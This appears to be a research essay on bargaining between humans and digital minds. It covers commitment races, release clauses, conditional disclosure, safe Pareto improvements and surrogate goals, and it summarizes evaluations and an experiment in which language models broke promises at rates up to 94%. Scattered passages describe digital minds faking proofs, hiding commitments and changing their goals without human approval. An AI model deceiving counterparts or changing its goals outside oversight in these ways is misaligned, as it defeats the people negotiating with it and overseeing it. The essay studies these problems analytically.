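The objection is that the policy that looks best beforehand depends on an agent's initial beliefs. Suppose each of two agents can claim either 30 or 10 units of a 40-unit surplus. If both claim 30, they get nothing, and if both claim 10, they share the surplus equally. An agent that expects the other to claim 10 more than half the time does better on average by always claiming 30. Two updateless agents that start with this belief will both claim 30. Each may then learn that it was wrong about the other, but it will still follow its policy.

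More intelligence may not solve the problem. Smarter agents would be better at finding ways to cooperate, but also at finding ways to take a little more for themselves. If their counterparts improve equally, the problem may get no easier, just as Go against a copy of oneself doesn't get easier with practice. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could escape commitment races by not simulating its counterpart until it had committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small clash between commitments from growing into a disaster. Nobody has yet shown whether advanced agents will reliably avoid these races or usually fall into them.

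### Committing first, or refusing to reward it

Humans have some advantage in a race to commit first because they can start now. If they published a limit years before building a particular digital mind, that mind would probably learn of the limit during training, so it could hardly make its own commitment without knowing about theirs. It might still follow a policy of ignoring human commitments. Humans who commit early must also set their limit with a poor idea of what digital minds could get without a deal, and an early limit can't preserve leverage that humans later lose.

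An open society would find it hard to avoid learning of a counterpart's commitments. Even during a recess, a parliament can't easily stop its members from reading the news. Humans could more realistically decline to inspect commitments that only tie digital minds to a demand, while still verifying promises that benefit both sides. But the two kinds of commitment may be hard to separate if they are in the same code, and digital minds may make binding commitments even if humans don't inspect them.

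Humans could also adopt a rule that makes aggressive commitments unprofitable. Suppose they consider an even split of the 40-unit surplus fair, and digital minds bind themselves to claim 30 units. If humans accept with a probability slightly below two-thirds, digital minds will average just under the 20 units they would have got by asking for a fair share. This rule requires humans to refuse some deals that would have left them better off, but they don't have to punish anyone or win a race to commit first.

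Humans would find it hard to commit to this rule, because once digital minds have made their claim, humans gain 10 units by accepting and nothing by refusing. They would probably need a public lottery that officials could not override. The rule also punishes honest disagreement about what is fair. If humans thought all the energy should be divided equally, they would consider digital minds entitled to only 10 units of the surplus. Digital minds that asked for 20 because they thought only the surplus should be divided equally would be turned down slightly more than half the time. The rule also can't deter digital minds that bound themselves before they knew about it.

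### When shorter and weaker commitments do better

Humans may not need to match the strongest commitments that digital minds can make. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea study negotiations in which two sides take turns making proposals. Before each proposal, each side can commit to a minimum share for that round only. Committing slightly reduces a side's payoff, and higher minimums reduce it more.

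The side that responds to the first proposal does better. The proposer has no reason to pay for a commitment, because it could make any acceptable offer without one. The responder can therefore claim everything except what the proposer would expect to get by waiting for the next round. If there is only one round and digital minds make the proposal, humans can claim the whole 40-unit surplus. With many rounds and negligible costs, the responder's share of the surplus approaches

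1/(1 + *δ*)

where *δ* (delta) is the value of getting something in the next round as a fraction of its value now. If *δ* is 0.9, the responder gets about 21 of the 40 units. If it is 0.5, the responder gets about 27. Without commitments, the proposer would have had the same advantage.

To use this advantage, humans could ask digital minds to make the first proposal and give their own delegates new instructions before each session. Humans would find it much easier to refuse anything below a set minimum for one session than for decades. But the advantage depends on a fixed order of proposals and on the digital minds' commitments lapsing too. A digital mind that had permanently rewritten itself could not simply receive new instructions. If commitments last, both sides have reason to claim as much as they can, which brings back the waste.

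In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur considers commitments that usually fail. In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, declared that his government would not back down on pensions and labour issues in talks with its creditors. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all of his red lines, in return for an €86 billion rescue package. Most observers had expected Greece to retreat, so Tatur asks what such announcements could achieve.

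In Tatur's model, each side announces a proposal and tries to commit to it, but the attempt has only a small chance of working. Each side sees the other's attempt but not whether it succeeded. If neither is bound, they settle between their two proposals. As the chances of success approach zero, the proposals converge and impasses almost disappear. If both sides haggle equally well and value every unit of the surplus equally, they divide it in proportion to their chances of success.

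Suppose humans' attempts to bind themselves work 1% of the time and digital minds' attempts work 3% of the time. Humans then get close to 10 of the 40 units and digital minds close to 30. In the earlier calculation, where commitments were much stronger but digital minds had the same three-to-one advantage, humans averaged 2.6 units and digital minds 26.6. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that both sides could gain if neither could bind itself firmly.

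Better haggling does not help digital minds here. If humans expect a compromise to land close to the digital minds' proposal, they have less to lose by insisting on their own, so digital minds have to open with a milder demand. If a compromise always landed three-quarters of the way towards the digital minds' proposal, this would cancel the digital minds' threefold advantage in commitment and produce an even split.

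Tatur also finds that large penalties for backing down often add no leverage. A side's leverage depends on how often it faces some penalty, provided that the penalty is occasionally high enough to stop it from backing down. Humans could therefore get much of the benefit of commitment from promises that are only sometimes hard to break. But they should not give up commitment altogether, because if only one side has any chance of binding itself, in the model that side gets the whole surplus.

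Two sides that start with weak commitments may go on to strengthen them. In Tatur's model, each side would choose a more reliable commitment device if the other could see the choice, because a side's share rises with the chance that its own commitment succeeds. Humans and digital minds might both benefit from a treaty that banned the strongest devices, but each would be tempted to break it. Humans might also have more trouble detecting violations, because digital minds could inspect human laws, but humans might not be able to read digital minds.

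## Building in conditions for release

If humans set a limit and then discover that digital minds have a better alternative than anyone thought, keeping to the limit will deprive both sides of the surplus from a deal. A release clause, which frees humans from the limit in circumstances they name beforehand, could prevent that. But it also gives digital minds a reason to bring about those circumstances, or to pretend that they have.

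In the uncertain version of the energy example, the best final offer is a limit of 50, which earns humans 42.5 units on average. This offer fails in the quarter of cases where digital minds could get between 50 and 60 units without a deal. Suppose humans add a clause that lets them accept an even split of the surplus if digital minds prove that their disagreement payoff is above 50. Their disagreement payoff averages 55 in those cases, which leaves a surplus of 25, so humans get 32.5 units on average instead of 20. Humans' overall average rises to about 45.6, and no deal fails.

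But if digital minds can fake the proof, they will always claim they could get 60, and an even split then gives humans only 30. Suppose digital minds always try to fake the proof, and a failed attempt reveals the truth but carries no penalty. The clause is then worth having only if fewer than one in five attempts succeeds.

Even perfect verification would not stop digital minds from really improving their alternative just to trigger the clause. If their alternative is worth 45 units, they get 50 under the limit. If they raised it to 51, perhaps by building more power stations, the clause would entitle them to 65.5. They would therefore be willing to spend 15 units on power stations they never meant to use.

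A narrower clause would weaken that temptation. Humans could promise only to match any alternative that the digital minds prove they have, plus a token amount (not included in the table).

| Humans' average payoff | No clause | Release to an even split | Release to match the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof is reliable | 42.5 | 45.6 | 48.8 |
| Digital minds always fake it | 42.5 | 30 | 40 |

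With the narrower clause, raising the alternative from 45 to 51 gains digital minds about one unit. But those with good alternatives would get almost nothing from a deal and might refuse it out of resentment, as people often do. Either clause is worth adding only if humans can check the proof.

### Releases that depend on what the other side has done

Humans could also make release depend on the other side's commitments. Suppose humans commit to demanding 50 of 100 units, but will accept whatever is left, down to 25, if digital minds have already committed to demanding more than 50. If digital minds happen to have committed to 60, the clause saves the deal, and humans get 40 units instead of 20. But digital minds that know about the clause will commit to 75. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that AIs might foresee such exploitation and so refuse to include any clause of this kind.

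Humans could limit the exception to commitments that a digital mind made before it could have known about the exception. That would cover honest accidents, such as messages that cross in transit, but somebody would have to establish when the digital mind bound itself. If it did so by privately rewriting its own code, it might be the only one who knows the date.

A safer clause would reward the other side for giving up commitments instead of making them. Humans could commit to 60 units but agree to an even split if digital minds renounced all commitments. Digital minds would nearly always accept, leaving humans with 40 units. Without the clause, humans would get 60 if digital minds stayed flexible and 20 if digital minds bound themselves to an incompatible demand. The clause therefore benefits humans only if they think an incompatible commitment is more likely than not. It also requires humans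 to verify that digital minds have no hidden commitments, which may be as hard as verifying that they have made a commitment.

### Proving strength without exposing weakness

Digital minds with a good alternative might want to prove it but be afraid to. Suppose they could get 57 units without a deal, but inspectors who visited their power stations to confirm this would also learn how to disable the stations. Under the clause that releases humans to an even split, proof would raise digital minds' share to 68.5 and humans' share from 20 to 31.5. But humans could then use what the inspectors learned to demand far more.

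*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyses a similar problem between two countries on the verge of war. The first offers to split some territory without knowing whether the second has a strong army. An inspection would show this, but would also reveal which of two places is the second country's weak point. The first country won't risk a sneak attack while it has to guess the location, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. So a strong second country refuses inspection. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and a strong second country fights.

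Economists have shown that people who can prove facts about themselves often end up revealing everything, since others take silence as a bad sign. That reasoning fails here because the proof itself is dangerous. DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional:

1. Before revealing anything, each side submits a rule that determines both what it will disclose and how it will act. Each rule can respond to the other side's rule.
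2. If both have submitted the agreed rules, they disclose their information and carry out the agreed settlement, which here would include a promise not to attack.
3. If one side has submitted anything else, the other tells it nothing and acts to punish it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such rules can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect while being punished. This includes every outcome that wastes nothing. In the simplest version, each side checks the other for one particular rule, so neither has to wait for the other to go first. This version is as fragile as programs that look for exact copies, so they also construct less rigid ones.

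The method assumes that nobody can disclose something false, so it makes honest proof safer without making fake proof harder. It also needs firm commitments from both sides. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack these abilities, and they present their result as an upper bound on what cooperation could achieve. Humans would have particular trouble with the promise not to attack, because they could not forget where the weak points were. An inspector that reported only the final figure would avoid this problem, if both sides could trust it.

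### A waiting period before commitments bind

Some clashes happen only because neither side knew what the other was doing. The boomerang protocol deals with these by delaying every commitment. Its name refers to the game of chicken, in which a driver might throw the steering wheel out of the window to show that he can't swerve. Under the protocol, the wheel comes back once, like a boomerang, and the driver can choose whether to catch it.

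Suppose the waiting period is 90 days. Digital minds publish a commitment to 70 units on the first day, and a human parliament that has not yet heard about it publishes a commitment to 50 on the second. Ordinarily they would be heading for a standoff. Under the protocol, each side must submit a final decision to keep or withdraw its commitment within its own 90 days. The side with the later deadline, here humans, may make its decision depend on the other's, so humans can decide to withdraw only if digital minds keep their commitment. If digital minds do keep it, humans get 30 units instead of 20, and if digital minds withdraw, the human limit of 50 stands.

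Both decisions stay sealed until the deadlines pass. Otherwise, each side would hurry to announce that it would never withdraw, and the race to commit would start again. To discourage leaks, the protocol lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. Neither side can shorten the waiting period, for the same reason.

The first side to publish still has an advantage, so the two sides would race to publish first, and digital minds would probably be faster. A further rule lets them improve on a hasty result. The side that publishes second may offer a commitment of its own in return for a change to the first side's. If digital minds had demanded 70 units of energy, for example, humans could promise them 65 units, plus land that digital minds value as much as another 10, on condition that they withdraw the demand. Humans would keep 5 more units of energy, so they would make this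 offer if the land was worth less than that to them.

The protocol works only for commitments that go through it, which is its main weakness. A treaty organisation or a computer network could run it, but a digital mind might bind itself elsewhere and present the result as final. Either side could also give its decision to a trusted agent to seal, and then announce what the agent would do. The side that committed later might refuse to yield even after seeing that the commitments conflict, hoping to frighten the other side or earn a reputation for ruthlessness. Human parliaments would find the protocol especially difficult because they would have to decide in secret. The best time to adopt such rules is before anyone knows who would benefit from breaking them.

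### Settling a clash less destructively

Another approach accepts that the two sides may still clash and tries to reduce the damage. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that each ends up at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however they would have bargained. The parties can adopt one without agreeing on what is fair or how likely a clash is. A rough precedent is single combat, in which two champions fought to settle a dispute that would otherwise have led to a battle.

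Suppose, as before, that a fight would destroy 40 units of energy and give humans a one-in-three chance of winning the other 60. The two sides could agree in advance to hold a lottery for all 100 units instead, with the same odds. The table gives each side's average share, with humans first.

| | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side insists on more than an even split | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 |
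| Only humans insist, on 55 | 55 / 45 | 55 / 45 |
| Only digital minds insist, on 75 | 25 / 75 | 25 / 75 |
| Both insist | 20 / 40 | 33 / 67 |

The agreement changes only the last row, and whoever would have won still wins. But it could easily backfire. Without the lottery, digital minds would give way when humans insist on 55 units, because the remaining 45 is better than the 40 they would get from a clash. With the lottery, they do better to insist too, and the same is true of humans when digital minds insist on 75. If both sides therefore always insist, humans get 33 units on average, which is less than the 40 they would get if neither did. So the agreement is safe only if both sides keep bargaining as though a clash would leave humans with 20 units and digital minds with 40.

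*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea and achieves this by having representatives do the bargaining. In its example, two countries want the same desert. If both send armies to claim it, they fight a war and each gets –3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 1. The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and send only a leader to make the claim. They reward the representatives as if two rival claims still meant –3 for each country, although each country would get 1. The representatives face the same choices and rewards as before, so they should make the same decisions.

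Each country's instruction must take effect only if the other gives the same one. Otherwise, one country could send its army while the other kept its own at home, and the armed country would get 5 and the unarmed one –5. Digital minds could perhaps build a representative that cared about the pretend loss. But human negotiators, and the voters they answered to, would know that a clash had become fairly harmless. Paying negotiators according to the pretend result might help, but it would be harder to make a whole electorate bargain as if it faced a disaster that everyone knew would not happen.

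In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study a case in which the parties play a "token game" that has no meaning of its own, after committing to act in the real dispute according to its result.

### Why a party might refuse

Joining an agreement may be a bad idea for one party even if everyone would benefit if all joined. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* identifies three risks. The other side may join and then demand more, as in the lottery. It may stay out and demand more from those who seem willing to join. Or both sides may want an agreement but insist on different ones. Humans might want a lottery for all the energy, for example, while digital minds want a guaranteed two-to-one split.

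Each side can guard against the first risk by requiring that its own decision to join not change the other's demands. DiGiovanni calls this participation independence. A stricter test is whether the other side would have made the same demands if it had known in advance that nobody else would join. A party that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% if it had not expected most parties to join, passes the first test but fails the second. Researchers have not settled which test matters. To apply either, humans would need to know what a digital mind would have done in circumstances that never arose.

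A party could also refuse because it has mistaken beliefs about a fight. If humans wrongly thought they would win two times in three, they would expect 40 units from fighting and reject a lottery that gave them 33.

Making the improvement smaller would reduce the temptation to demand more. If a clash left humans with 24 units and digital minds with 44, either side would still do better by giving way than by clashing, as long as the demands were the 55 and 75 in the table. A clash would waste 32 units instead of 40, but insisting would also become slightly less risky.

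*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses similar reasoning to guarantee each side a minimum. It considers parties that can read each other's conditional commitments. Each party keeps its original demands but adds an offer to renegotiate if those demands clash. Under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, each prefers to add the offer, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. The offer doesn't give the other side a reason to provoke a clash, because a clash would get it no more than complete surrender would.

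The guarantee matters most when conflict would be catastrophic. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, gives the example of two nations that dispute territory worth 100 units and would each lose 50 in a war. With the guarantee, neither does worse than zero. The guarantee would add nothing in the energy example, because each side already gets as much from an impasse as it would from conceding the whole surplus.

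Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the argument also has a gap. It assumes that a party will not bargain harder against someone who has added the offer, but if the offer is unconditional, that party has little to lose by doing so. Macé and colleagues suggest making the offer only to those who don't bargain harder in response, though they say they are not very confident that this works.

### Whether AI systems will keep these options open

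DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs would probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without special help, but thinks they or their developers could first rule them out by mistake. An AI might rush into a crude commitment, or a developer might forbid it to change its goals without human approval, which sounds like an obvious safety measure. But one proposed improvement requires an AI to adopt a "surrogate goal", something harmless that it cares about slightly more than its real goal, so that anyone who wants to threaten it will target the harmless thing instead. If a war had killed the humans whose approval it needed, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is left to ask. Humans might hesitate to write any exception into a rule meant to stop an AI from changing its goals.

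In an agenda published in April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models close off these options. It will check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment. It will also check whether models understand safe Pareto improvements, suggest one where it would clearly help, and look for relevant information before a high-stakes decision. The testing is meant to start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations in which models instruct other agents, and later to more elaborate simulated worlds. The Center will also test whether models do better after reading about the subject.

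DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about these ideas, even with plenty of background material, but he expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts. It is also uncertain how much tests of today's models will reveal about later ones. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), published after the agenda, set out next steps for the tests and tried to define which behaviour is unambiguously bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reported that the group had posted a brief account of its first tests and that a staff shortage was holding back the work.

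### Contracts that AI agents negotiate for themselves

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (July 2026), Wyse, Bustos and colleagues let language models write their own binding agreements in a two-player game on a four-by-four board of coloured squares. Each player had to cross to the far corner, giving up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. One player started with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the corner earned 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over.

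Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards. Both players could finish alone on 20 of them, neither could on another 20, and only one could on the other 40. Each of six models played against a copy of itself. In the main version, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves but could also break those promises. On average they broke 32% of them, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

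In other games, the players could first negotiate a contract, which another model turned into code that transferred the chips automatically. The two players' combined score rose from 77% of the maximum to 89%. On boards where only one player could finish alone, the weaker player earned 68% more than without a contract, while the stronger player had no significant gain. The models often agreed to supply chips for equal numbers of squares, even when one of them needed a deal much less. But when contracts divided points instead of squares, only one player received any points from the other on 39% of these boards. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers did especially well. The form of a contract can therefore affect how much of their leverage the parties use.

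Contracts in ordinary language did worse than contracts in code. A judge model reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered a move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 46% of the time with these contracts, compared with 61% with no contract and 79% with coded contracts. The players seem to have relied too heavily on what they had agreed, and they proposed fewer than half as many further trades as players with coded contracts. The judge was highly accurate, so misreading does not explain the gap.

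A human limit with release conditions would need some of the precision of code, but it would also have to cope with events nobody had foreseen. Wyse and colleagues warn that coded contracts may do less well when such events occur. In their experiment, the board never changed, the players met only once, and nobody could renegotiate, so it did not test release clauses. The models were also well behind the best available at the time, and most played each board only once.

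### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

A clause can release humans from a mistake only if they think to include it before they commit, which is a reason to wait until they know more. But waiting can make a deal impossible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares the problem to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards.

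Forethought's main example concerns the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own progress. Each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources while the other is left with 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each. If both care about proportional gains, going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, a fiftieth of what the agreement would give them.

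An even split would suit both sides unless one had more than about a 92% chance of winning. By the same formula, a side with a 99% chance would give up to 880 units for certainty, but a side sure of winning would give up nothing. Forethought adds that shared power would prevent one ruler from imposing a single set of values on everyone, and would give people with different values more room to trade.

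Humans and digital minds could in principle make a similar deal while neither knew which would become stronger. The deal would depend on digital minds disliking risk as much as Forethought assumes the two countries do. A digital mind that valued every unit equally and had a 90% chance of winning would insist on about 9,000 units, whereas one that cared about proportional gains would accept 4,000. The weaker side would also need a way to make the winner keep its promise, and Forethought is unsure whether even the two countries could do this.

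Uncertainty about values can make deals possible too. Forethought imagines two people who agree that one will pay the other if later research settles a moral question, such as which theory of consciousness is right. Humans who doubt that digital minds are sentient could likewise promise them a larger share if they turn out to be. Forethought suggests that an AI could judge such questions, but here it might be deciding whether beings like itself deserve more.

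The main argument against early agreements is that people may not yet be wise enough to make them. Someone might sign away a share of future resources because they can't imagine wanting it, and later think of many uses for it. If their labour is no longer worth much, they may never earn it back. Forethought cites the vouchers for shares of the national wealth that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

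Forethought proposes allowing some early deals with safeguards. One safeguard is a cap, such as letting nobody commit more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Another is a procedure for cancelling a deal if a later review finds that a party badly misjudged it, given what anyone could have known at the time. A bad outcome alone would not be grounds for cancelling, since every insurance contract leaves one side worse off in hindsight. By that test, humans could escape a limit they had set without reading the available evidence about digital minds' alternatives, but they would need a separate clause to escape one that a later invention had made too high.

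The parties could also agree for a fixed period and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one side has become stronger by the review, the new terms will favor that side, and both may race to gain strength before it. Humans who expect to lose leverage would want review dates for their own limit, which may prove too high, and none for the digital minds' promises to them. Digital minds that expected to grow stronger would want the reverse.
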